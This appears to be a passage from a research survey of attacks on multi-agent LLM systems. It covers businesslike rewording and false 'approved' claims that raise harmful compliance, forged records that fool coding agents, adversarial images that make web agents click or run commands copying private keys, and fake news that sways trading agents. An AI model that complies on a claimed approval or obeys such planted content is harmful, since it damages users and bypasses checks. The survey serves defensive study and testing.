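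The difference in compliance between the original and reworded requests measures the effect of businesslike language. On another 84 requests, adapted from publicly available safety tests, rewording raised compliance by 16 percentage points in GPT and Gemini and by 24 in DeepSeek, but by only 0.3 in Claude. Nobody has checked by hand that every reworded request still asks for the same harm. Some of the extra compliance may therefore come from models helping with tasks that no longer looked harmful, which is a different fault from obeying a harmful request because it sounds official.

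Adding the planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered GPT's compliance by 23 points, mainly because the planner refused some requests. On the original requests, GPT complied in 6% of cases when the planner refused and in 79% when the planner wrote out steps. A planner can protect the system by refusing, but breaking a harmful request into steps doesn't seem to make the executor more careful.

The approval prompt included the claim that the planner had "validated and approved" the task, although the planner's instructions asked only for clear steps, not for a check. The prompt raised compliance by 2 points in GPT, 11 in Gemini and 16 in DeepSeek and lowered it by 17 in Claude, but none of these changes is significant after correction for the number of tests. In a further test, where each model served as its own planner, the prompt raised compliance by 23 points in GPT, 18 in Gemini and 21 in DeepSeek,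 all significant after correction, while Claude again complied slightly less.

Changing the executor's instructions made a larger difference. When the prompt asked it to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell from 60% in both models to 13% in GPT and 23% in DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt that mentioned neither approval nor evaluation, and GPT's compliance rose to 70%. For GPT, asking for a judgement seems to have mattered more than removing the approval. The study reports no results for harmless tasks with the independent-evaluation prompt, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work that prompt would block. Hu gave monitors a similar instruction to reject unverified authorisation, but the results were inconsistent. Some monitors remained vulnerable, and others refused legitimate requests.

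The exact rates deserve little weight. The executors were small models without real tools, so "complied" means they wrote a compliant answer. A language model judged those answers, and it counted 13 to 28 points more compliance than the stricter of two other judges, depending on the executor. Agreement between the judges was only moderate. In a smaller sample, GPT's rewording effect disappeared under one judge, while DeepSeek's stayed between 13 and 16 points under all three.

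A model that is safe when tested separately can be much less safe in a pipeline. Gemini was the safest executor when it received the original requests directly, with a rate of 8.9%. In the full pipeline, its rate was 38.9% with Claude as planner and 75.6% with Gemini as its own planner.

### A near-tie and a firm decision look the same

If a message reports an approval that nobody gave, someone can check that claim. But a message can also make an answer look certain without saying that it is, because the message has room for only one answer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering. An uncertain decision is passed on as output that shows no sign of the uncertainty, and the next component trusts it more than it should.

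Suppose an agent must choose one of three search queries. Write π for the probabilities it gives them and Φ for the step that picks the most probable one, so that

> message = Φ(π)

Shi and colleagues compare two cases:

| State of the agent | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm decision | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Near-tie | 36% | 34% | 30% |

The search tool receives query 1 in both cases. The agent's uncertainty is about 0.34 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. If the next component calculates a risk score from the query alone, the score must be the same for both. A caption likewise omits the captioning model's uncertainty between "waiting" and "loitering".

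The argument is sound, but it applies less widely than it first seems to. The next component often has the original question as well as the query, and may detect on its own that the question is ambiguous. It could also give the first agent the same question several times and check whether the answer changes, though this multiplies the compute required.

### Can the doubt travel with the message?

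Shi and colleagues used repeated runs of this kind to measure uncertainty. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and counted the model as uncertain if the answers fell into many groups of similar size. A predictor then received one answer, with or without a further signal, and predicted whether the model had been uncertain. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks an uncertain case above a certain one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

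| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that doubt needs a "latent carrier", a signal taken from the model's internal numerical state. This signal clearly did best, but the description in words achieved about two thirds of its improvement in AUROC over the answer alone. They acknowledge that an internal signal, like latent communication, needs compatible models and is harder for people to read.

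The accuracy column is less impressive given that the model was uncertain, by the study's strict definition, on about 79% of the 600 questions. If the predictor's test used the same definition and a similar mix, always answering "uncertain" would have been as accurate as reading the description. The test also measured only how well doubt could be predicted, not whether a second agent given the internal signal would search again, ask for help or otherwise act better than one given a sentence.

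There are good reasons to distrust a model's stated confidence, though. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence across 30 models and 10 tasks and found that they matched only weakly on individual questions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would stand by an answer much better than whether the answer was right. Internal signals can also reflect commitment rather than correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain in Shi and colleagues' test.

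Models respond to such sentences whether or not they are accurate. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, paused models at the end of their reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then chose between answering alone and calling a tool. Models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points in nine open models and by 53 to 70 points in two larger ones.

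The changes in the model's decisions had little to do with whether it needed help. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, 2 points better than chance. The researchers had inserted the sentences without regard to the model's ability, so the model could have done better only by weighing each sentence against its own knowledge of the problem. The sentences were in the first person and appeared inside the model's own reasoning, so a remark from another agent might have less influence.

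A plain statement of confidence therefore has a strong effect on the next agent, but its reliability varies. Stating the specific doubt would probably help more. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the question is where the composer of a film's soundtrack was born, but the film had two composers. "Two people are credited, and it's unclear which one is meant" gives the next agent something to check, unlike "70% confident". This may also be why the description did better than the numerical score in their test.

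### Expert, long-winded and polite peers

An agent that decides for a group has to judge how far to trust each member's opinion. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the answers and reasons of five peers, some instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Honest peers did little harm to its decisions and sometimes improved them, but three dishonest peers out of five usually did serious damage.

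To vary expertise, the researchers changed the model that wrote the wrong arguments. On hard exam questions, a deciding agent built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% when three copies of itself argued against the right answer and 22.6% when three copies of the larger Qwen2.5 14B did. The deciding agent knew the others only as "agent 1", "agent 2" and so on, so it could respond to the quality of their arguments but not to their reputations. GPT-4o is generally stronger than Qwen2.5 14B but misled the agent less, leaving its score at 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from the same model family are more persuasive.

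They also let a single dishonest peer write more, from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the honest peers kept to one sentence. Accuracy fell most on short stories that contained the answer to a question about a person. On the stories about gender, the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9%. On the exam questions, it fell by at most 1.7 points in any subject area. Length itself may not be the cause, because a longer argument can also contain more false reasons.

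Rhetorical style had less consistent effects. Claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered the larger model's accuracy on exam questions. When a story gave too little information to answer the question, those two styles and emotional appeals lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points, but none of the three did when the story contained the answer. Rhetoric did not make the smaller model easier to mislead, and the model sometimes did better with it than without it.

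The deciding agent's prompt asked it to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", which is close to an instruction to defer. The models are also old, and the newest Anthropic model in the study was Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), agents played a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. Changing the range of a player's language, or how blunt or friendly it was, had no reliable effect on the other agents' trust or votes, even though they could tell that the range differed. An agent's manner alone may affect other agents less than the reasons it gives.

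A model that can't check the evidence can be much more likely to accept a wrong answer from an agent that claims to be an expert than from a peer. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had models answer 180 questions from a text, then removed the text and had another agent contradict them. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer on 78 questions when a peer contradicted it and on 176 when an expert did. GPT-5.5 switched on none for a peer and 20 for an expert, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on none for either. When the text stayed visible, 12 of the 13 models never switched, even for an expert with a citation. The other, GPT-3.5-turbo, switched on half the questions.

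### One forged record in a coding agent's files

The main experiment in Wang and Mannby's study used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can hand a search to a sub-agent, often a cheaper model, and read its report. The researchers filled a folder with records about fictional events, added forgeries without removing the genuine records, and asked the agents questions with two possible answers. Each forgery had two visible faults: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

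One forgery was a note signed by a "senior archivist", who claimed that earlier readers had misread the record. Another attack combined this note with a false correction and several later sources that repeated the error. The table shows how often the answer was wrong.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads them alone | Strong model relies on the cheaper model | Strong model relies on an equally strong one |
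|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Code, combined forgeries | 1% | 76% | 42% | 0% |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0% | 32% | 24% | 1% |

Wang and Mannby argue that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The result for the archivist's note fits that claim, but with the combined forgeries the system did much better than its weaker reader. Some forgeries fooled the strong model even when it didn't delegate. Codex accepted a plain false correction in 172 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, compared with 180 of 180 when it delegated. Delegation did the most harm with forgeries that a careful reader would catch but a careless one would miss. The researchers forced the agents to delegate, so the figures don't show how often these failures would happen in ordinary use.

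The sub-agent's report often left out the reason for suspicion. With the combined forgeries, Claude Code's strong model noticed the missing catalogue information in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. Only 96 of the cheaper model's 180 reports mentioned that the information was missing. The final answer was wrong in 22% of cases when the report mentioned it and 64% when it didn't. For the archivist's note alone, the difference was small and could be due to chance, so the omission is probably only part of the explanation.

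Models also adopted a false report more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result (85% of cases) than when the same text arrived as a message from a peer (46%). This may be because agents learn to treat tool results as data and peers' messages as opinions, although here both contained the same second-hand claim.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

In another of Wang and Mannby's tests, five strong models had to relay the conclusion of a worker that an attacker had misled. They repeated its mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When they had access to the original text, they made no mistakes. Without it, they had no other information about the question, so accepting the worker's conclusion was reasonable, and the fault lay with whoever designed a pipeline that withheld the text.

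Approval can be treated like any other evidence, and it is weaker the more often the approver lets bad requests through. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Claude planner refused 47% of harmful requests when they were worded openly, but only 9% when they were reworded in businesslike language. Suppose that 90% of incoming requests are legitimate and the planner passes all of those. Its approval then raises the probability that a request is legitimate from 90% to about 94% if the harmful requests are worded openly, but only to about 91% if they use businesslike language. An executor that drops its own check because of such an approval loses far more than it gains.

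Verifying who sent an approval doesn't show that the approval is correct. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, starts from the observation that a signature proves who sent a claim, but the sender's claim is what is in doubt. If a customer-service agent misreads a failed tool call as a success and reports an approved refund, the payments agent still sends the money, even if it has correctly identified the sender.

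Deference makes more sense when the other agent has seen something that the receiver can't see, or when checking would take more effort than avoiding a mistake is worth. For the coding agents, checking took little effort. Telling the strong model only that the files might be unreliable reduced wrong answers from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. Having the sub-agent quote the original record reduced them to 3 in 40, and the difference between these two results could be chance. Wang and Mannby also tried their attack in a code repository, where one search is enough to check a claim, and it did not work there.

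## How far can an attacker steer an agent through its descriptions?

Many attackers control much less than the forger in Wang and Mannby's experiment, who could add files to the agent's own folder. In a typical case described in *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a merchant or advertiser supplies one image in a fixed part of a page on a trustworthy website, but can't change the rest of the page, the user's request or the agent's instructions. On a social network, the equivalent is a single post. A company that praises its own tool has similarly limited control, but the attackers in this section also use invented news and images altered to mislead a model.

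### The agent as a graph

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework to measure how far such an attack gets. The framework represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are the environment and the agent's components, such as a captioner, a policy model that chooses actions and an evaluator that checks results. Each edge carries one node's output to another node that reads it.

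Each edge has a weight, which is the highest attack success rate that the output on this edge could cause by itself, assuming the attacker doesn't also attack anything further downstream:

> weight of an edge = share of runs in which a reader that followed this output perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal

Suppose an attacker corrupts 80% of the captions, and the policy model follows a corrupted caption half the time. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that always followed corrupted captions would carry out the attack in 80% of runs. The edge leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because 40% of the model's actions serve the attacker. This policy model therefore halves the risk. A weight depends only on the components before the edge, so engineers who replace the policy model can keep the 0.8 and need to measure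 only the new model's actions.

This all-or-nothing scoring suits captions that contain a command or a false claim better than captions that contain only evaluative words. A caption that calls a product "world-class" gives the agent nothing definite to follow, so it could score 0 even if the word makes a purchase more likely.

### Attacks on captions

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 attack tasks for test versions of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. In each task, the agent came across the attacker's item while working on an ordinary request. The attacker wanted the agent to misreport something about the item, such as its colour or price, or to do something the user hadn't asked for, such as adding it to the cart. The attacker could alter one image, which filled less than 5% of the page's pixels, and the changes were too small for a person to notice.

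The researchers kept only tasks that a good agent could complete without interference, and they started each run on the page with the altered image. The results therefore measure what agents do once they see the image, not how often they would come across one. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the policy model.

| Captions the agent used | Corrupted captions | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
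| From a separate open model | 92% | 31% |
| Written by GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| None | – | 10% |

Designers add captions to make agents more capable, but here the agent without captions was the hardest to attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attackers had full access to the separate captioning model but not to GPT-4o. That advantage is realistic, though, since captioners often run on the user's device and tend to be open models. Attackers who could add text to the listing succeeded in 40% of cases, and when the agent used such a captioner, attackers who could alter only an image did almost as well.

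GPT-4o also had the screenshot, and it acted on only about a third of the corrupted captions from the separate model. Telling it to trust the screenshot over the text made no difference. Its predecessor, GPT-4V, was easier to mislead, with an attack success rate of 67%.

Wu and colleagues then added an evaluator, which could reject the agent's first attempt and write advice for a second. The attacker's success fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a clean caption, but rose to 36% when the evaluator, like the agent, received the corrupted one. With the corrupted caption, the evaluator approved more of the attacker's results, and it sometimes rejected a good result and wrote advice that led the agent towards the attacker's goal. They also tested a component that scored possible actions before the agent chose one. The attacker's success fell to 26% when this component was sound and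 rose to 38% when it was attacked. Each component helped only when it had information that the attacker couldn't alter.

### Newer web and computer-use agents

Corrupting a caption doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended click on the attacker's item. By this standard, the 2024 method succeeded in about 9% of cases when it targeted captions. In agents without a captioner, it targeted the model's stated reasons instead and succeeded in about 15%. One difficulty for the attacker is that real pages change. The item may move, appear beside different products or get a different label in the list the agent chooses from.

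Han and colleagues designed an attack that allowed for these changes. It succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. The tests covered 2,250 tasks, most of them on 13 public websites, where the researchers swapped the image inside their own browser and uploaded nothing. With one agent, the image caused the wrong click in 90.0% of cases, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider.

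This attack needs no false caption, because the image directly influences the agent's choice of action. An engineer who read the agent's intermediate outputs might find nothing wrong. Comparing independently written captions with what the agent saw had almost eliminated the 2024 caption attack, but it lowered this attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 90.5%.

The attackers had full access to the agent's code and model while preparing the image, and all the models were open. Several, such as LLaVA-1.5, were years old. An image prepared for one model worked on closely related models in 81% to 94% of cases, but on other model families in only 4.5% to 24%. The 91.9% rate is therefore a worst case for open agents, and the study gives no rate for the closed models that most people use.

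*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar attack through to changes on the user's computer. The user asked for something harmless, such as a short work log, and the agent visited a web page with one altered image. The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that would copy a private key, change a settings file or stop a service. The table shows how far the attack got in 120 cases for each of five open models.

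| Model | Model wrote the command | Agent's software accepted it as an action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

A test of the model's text alone would rate UI-TARS as the most vulnerable, although it never did any damage. But its zero is weak evidence of safety, because Liu and colleagues attribute its failures to wrong clicks, repeated actions and drifting off the task. A more competent agent that wrote the same command might well have carried it out. The first column also seems to rely partly on stored screenshots, and some of the drop to the second column may come from small differences in how the live page appeared.

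The attack depended on where the image was on the page. In a separate check, the image produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 when the researchers moved it elsewhere. When the attack worked, the agent sometimes ran the command and then finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

### False facts and negative narratives

Altered images are little help in understanding evaluative words, because their effect doesn't depend on anything a person could read in them. News posts are written in ordinary sentences, so they make it easier to compare the effects of false facts and tone alone. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a trading agent on GPT-4o-mini that read market data and news about 15 American stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one invented item to the news and counted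 how often the agent changed its action or the number of shares. In 150 repeat runs with nothing added, the decision never changed.

| Added item | Decision changed |
|---|---|
| False fact, such as the arrest of the chief executive | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A few favourable or unfavourable points, with advice to consider only those | 53% |
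| Narrative about market mood, without specific facts | 51% |
| Commands aimed at the agent, such as to ignore its instructions | 14% |

A false fact was the most effective, but a narrative that reported no event still changed half the decisions. In one example, the narrative around the stock "has turned decisively negative" and traders increasingly see its management as incompetent.

The whole 51% shouldn't be credited to tone. The example also makes a factual claim about what traders think of the management, and gives advice by suggesting that worsening sentiment alone may justify betting against the stock. The study had no neutral text of the same length for comparison, and Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect from simply adding a block of text. The 53% for selected points has a similar problem, because the points in the published example, including three analysts'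 upgrades, came from the researchers rather than from real news.

The more important difference may be in how well an attacker can control the direction of the trade. In a second set of tests, the items imitated 22 kinds of market news. Regulatory news changed 67% of decisions, and narratives changed 26%. Overall, 87% of changed decisions matched the direction the item was meant to encourage, but only 52% did for narratives. The narrative figure is imprecise because it comes from just 23 changed decisions, but it suggests that a gloomy or cheerful narrative can change an agent's decision without giving the attacker much control over its direction.

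When the agent's own indicators already supported buying, a false fact still changed the decision every time. The other kinds of item were much less effective than usual, and most failed.

Wang and Saxena report that a false claim about a chief executive's arrest changed every decision, but changed none when they removed either its source or its signs of urgency. They conclude that the agent responds to marks of credibility and not to the claim, which they describe as unchanged. However, the removed phrases included "trading halt", which any trader would want to know about, and "this morning", which dates the event. The result also comes from one stock, with five runs per version. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced the attack's success by 60% to 80%, so the agent did give some weight to expressed doubt.

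The difference between the effects of false facts and tone may be smaller in reasoning models. On five stocks, two false facts changed 100% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 93% of GPT-4o's and 43% of GPT-5's. A narrative changed 53%, 33% and 40%, respectively. The false facts changed far fewer of GPT-5's decisions than GPT-4o's, but the narrative changed no fewer. Each narrative figure comes from only 15 runs, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent model.

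Most of these tests also placed the invented item under a label marking it as adversarial. In a separate test of a dozen strong items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the label was present, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. Results can differ greatly from ordinary use when the prompt reveals the purpose of the test, as Bose's prompts did by naming the framing experiment.

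### From analysts to traders

In some trading systems, analyst agents read the news and a trader agent acts on their reports. Wang and Saxena tested one example of each of the five kinds of invented information on eight stocks, using a single agent and three kinds of team. The table shows how often the action changed.

| System | False fact | Narrative | Average of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
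| Single agent | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 12% | 3% | 28% |
| Three analysts, then aggregator, then trader | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 100% | 20% | 74% |

In every run, at least one agent's report repeated distinctive words from the invented item, including the many runs where the trade didn't change. A search of the messages for those words would therefore have rated all three teams the same. According to Wang and Saxena, the trader in the first two teams received a hedged summary and declined to act on it. Debate gave almost no protection, apparently because the analysts' discussion made the invented item look like a shared conclusion.

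Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured the spread of negative sentiment more directly by recording each agent's numerical forecasts. One analyst agent read social media, two others read news and company accounts, and a coordinator combined their reports. The attacker's strongly negative posts about Apple made up 15% to 75% of what the social media analyst read.

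At 15%, the analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 and the coordinator's by 0.41, on the system's own scale. At 75%, the falls were 1.41 and 0.59. The other analysts weakened the effect, but the coordinator's forecast still fell by roughly half as much as the analyst's. The first 15% of posts produced more than half of the analyst's total shift. Posts that were positive or negative at random moved either forecast by at most 0.36, which suggests that the consistent direction mattered more than the presence of extra posts.

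The attack lowered the monthly return of a single agent that read all the sources itself by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with at most 4.4 points for the team. A team with one coordinator looking only for good signs and another only for bad ones lost at most 1.3 points. The same general pattern appeared with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Sua and colleagues tested one stock over one month in 2021, so the returns are less informative than the forecasts. They also didn't separate tone from content, and a negative post can contain an invented claim as well as a gloomy opinion. Either way, one attacker wrote all the posts, so an agent that treats them as independent opinions counts the same source more than once.

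A trading agent that chooses freely among its tools can earn less with false news than with no news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed the same month of real prices to such an agent with and without news. It earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with invented crises and breakthroughs. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.83% with the invented news and took smaller risks. Yan and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps partly protected it, but the comparison includes no run of that agent without the invented news, so the size of the protection is unclear.

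### One-sided selections of ordinary items

An attacker who controls what an agent reads may be able to steer it by selection alone, without inventing or exaggerating anything. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) gave agents mirrored collections of individually ordinary documents about remote work, each collection leaning one way, and compared their answers on six decisions. A one-sided selection shifted a susceptible model's decisions, but reordering the same documents did not.

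This attacker has more power than one who can publish a single post, because choosing which documents the agent sees requires influence over a search engine, a recommendation system or the agent's memory. The attack is also harder to catch, because a filter that checked each document for false claims or loaded words would find none to remove. A warning about where the documents came from did not reliably help.

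Susceptibility varied between models, and an agent's response to five documents was a good predictor of its response to a different set of 45. Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent and found that the 45 documents had no significant effect on any one of them. All the documents concerned one artificial subject, so an agent that isn't swayed on remote work could still be easier to sway on another topic.

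## Which message formats and checks stop a bad description?

A filter that processes documents one at a time can't detect a one-sided selection. Most other failures happen within a single message, so engineers can change the message's format or add a check before the next agent acts on it. Changing the format usually takes less work, because it may require only a new prompt.

### Facts and errors in five formats

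*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how well five formats preserve facts when models pass a message along a chain. Each message began as a short brief with twelve invented facts, such as who owns a task, when it is due and what is forbidden. A model rewrote the brief in the assigned format, another copy of the model rewrote the result, and so on for six steps. Each copy saw only the previous message and was told to pass on everything. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

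DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strong model, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Adding analysis at each step made its messages 24% to 53% longer but had no measurable effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weak model, preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. For the weak model, the table also gives the share of facts that still appeared in their original wording. For three of the formats, this share is 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the share measured with questions, probably because some messages kept the right words but mixed up how they were related.

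| Format | After one step | After six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Lines of subject, predicate and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Lines of keys and values | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The weak model lost many facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but few afterwards. Between the first step and the sixth, scores on the questions fell by 4.7 percentage points with JSON and by 14 to 22 points with the other formats. Zeng suggests that fixed fields help because each fact has a stable place. The key-value format had no fixed set of keys, and its score fell three times as much as JSON's.

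Even so, the instructed prose did slightly better than JSON, though the difference could be chance. With the strong model, it preserved every fact and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON. If all the models in a pipeline are capable, a one-sentence instruction may therefore work as well as a schema (a fixed set of fields).

These results are compatible with Ghafouri and Ferrara's finding that hedges disappear quickly. Ghafouri and Ferrara told their model to share the important parts of a message, whereas Zeng's had to pass on everything. Zeng's test also measured names, numbers and rules, not words such as "probably".

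Zeng then tested whether a format helps models correct an error. After the third step, a program replaced the task owner's name with a name that wasn't in the brief, and the weak model continued the chain. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did in unaltered chains. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The models didn't correct it in any format, but they had no means of doing so because nothing else in the brief indicated the right name. The result might differ for an error that contradicts another part of the message.

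Strict formats don't reliably improve communication. In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) gave each of 25 agents a coded message that only one other agent could decode. The agents had to pass these messages through their neighbours, using either fixed fields or free text. Average success was higher with free text for seven of eleven open models and lower for the other four. When the agents formed a line, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate was 55% with fixed fields and 96% with free text. When they formed a ring, Gemma 4 31B's success rate was 89% with fixed fields and 77% with free text. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

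### A caption with separate fields

A format can still make a judgement easier to recognise and discount. The loaded doorway caption could become this invented record:

```
observation:   man in dark jacket stands at front door for 4 minutes;
               looks through window twice; does not ring
source:        front_door_camera, 21:14:05 to 21:18:05
confidence:    two looks through window: high
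               same man as on Tuesday: low (face not visible)
judgement:     suspicious
judged_by:     captioning model, from this recording only
restriction:   no police call until the resident confirms
               that she expected nobody
```

The `observation` field lets the agent form its own judgement and combine the facts with other information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show how exchanging only conclusions can fail. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing from each other's estimates, but can tell whether the connectors match if they share the types.

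Chu and Shen express the loss as

> reporting loss = I(Y; U | S, P)

Here Y is the outcome, U is everything the agents observed, S is what they all know, and P is the set of probabilities they report. The loss is how much more a reader who has S and P could learn about Y from U. It is zero for some tasks, such as combining independent sensor readings of one machine. In a test with orders and product specifications, a model that received the specifications was right in 60 of 60 cases, while combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in only 44. At the front door, the captioning model might see a plumbing firm's logo while the resident's calendar shows which firm she booked. A caption that gives only a probability of danger omits the logo, so it can't be matched against the calendar.

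The `source` field lets the agent or a person find the four minutes of video and check the description. The field is useful only if the agent can access and interpret the recording. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends documenting which agents see raw tool output, which see only summaries, and whether an agent can request new evidence. It warns that unsupported claims can spread through shared notes unless their source and status stay attached.

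The `confidence` field shows which statements most need checking, and "face not visible" gives the agent something specific to check. If someone has measured how often this captioning model calls innocent visitors "suspicious", the `judged_by` field helps the agent decide how much weight to give the word. The agent can also count the word as one opinion if three later messages repeat it with the same `judged_by` value.

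The `restriction` field keeps the rule about the police separate from the description of the man. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang and colleagues tested a similar schema, with separate fields for facts, limits on sharing and local context. Sun and colleagues found no forbidden actions when compression kept a blocker's fields.

No schema can ensure that the upstream model puts each word in the right field. "Loiters at front door" is valid text for `observation`, and Zeng's results suggest that later models could copy it as faithfully as a fact. A closed list of verbs such as "stands", "walks" and "rings" would exclude "loiters", but it would also stop the model from reporting that a man is working at the lock with a wire. The record can still omit that the man at the door checked his phone, and the agent can still give "suspicious" too much weight. In Wang's tool listings, separate fields reduced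 the effect of praise but didn't remove it.

### Can a detector find loaded language?

Searching the `observation` field for words from a list would produce false alarms, because context often determines whether a word is loaded. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* used 5,043 sentences from hospital discharge summaries, each with a potentially stigmatising expression such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". Human annotators judged only 64.4% of them stigmatising. The rest either did not describe the patient's behaviour or described it neutrally or with sympathy. A word list that flagged every sentence would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

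Language models did better. Without examples, the best scored 0.858 on F1, and with 32 labelled sentences the best scored 0.901. A smaller model trained on 3,543 labelled sentences scored 0.931. Flagging every sentence would score about 0.78, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The trained models' detection rates also varied more between age groups, by up to 10.8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for prompted models.

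Detection can be much worse on whole notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested small Llama models on 3,643 notes, about half of them stigmatising. The most accurate set-up caught 94.1% of the stigmatising notes but flagged 52.6% of the clean ones. Without examples, the same model flagged 1.7% of the clean notes but caught 15.2% of the stigmatising ones. Some of the false alarms were neutral descriptions of severe illness.

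If stigmatising notes were rare, most flags would be false alarms. Himmelstein and colleagues found listed terms in 2.5% of notes. If that share of notes were stigmatising, the most accurate set-up would correctly flag about 24 of every 1,000 notes and wrongly flag about 513. A larger, newer model would probably do better. But neither study tested whether removing the flagged language changes a later model's decision, and Huang and colleagues found that neutral rewriting had only a limited benefit.

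### Asking the sender a question

When a caption says only that a man is "suspicious", the agent could ask what he did. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and how to word it. It was trained first on a stronger model's examples and then by trial and error, with rewards for questions that resolved the problem and penalties for asking too often.

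The researchers first examined 824 logs and sorted the errors in messages into four kinds. Distorted information accounted for 36.8%, missing details for 29.1%, unclear references for 27.3% and tasks beyond an agent's abilities for 6.8%. Adding AgentAsk to four existing systems raised their average accuracy on mathematics, general knowledge and programming by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 in the same role raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points. In one system tested on school mathematics, AgentAsk increased running time by 8% and cost by about 5%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%.

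AgentAsk resolved 82.5% of cases with missing details but only 58.3% of those with unclear references. A case counted as resolved if AgentAsk determined that no further question was needed, so a confident but wrong reply could count as a success.

Chu and Shen's experiments suggest that asking a question helps when the full information doesn't fit in a message. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 service decisions, and another knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the team answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent first said which entry it needed, but only 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing which one was needed. The advantage disappeared when a more compact code let the whole table fit.

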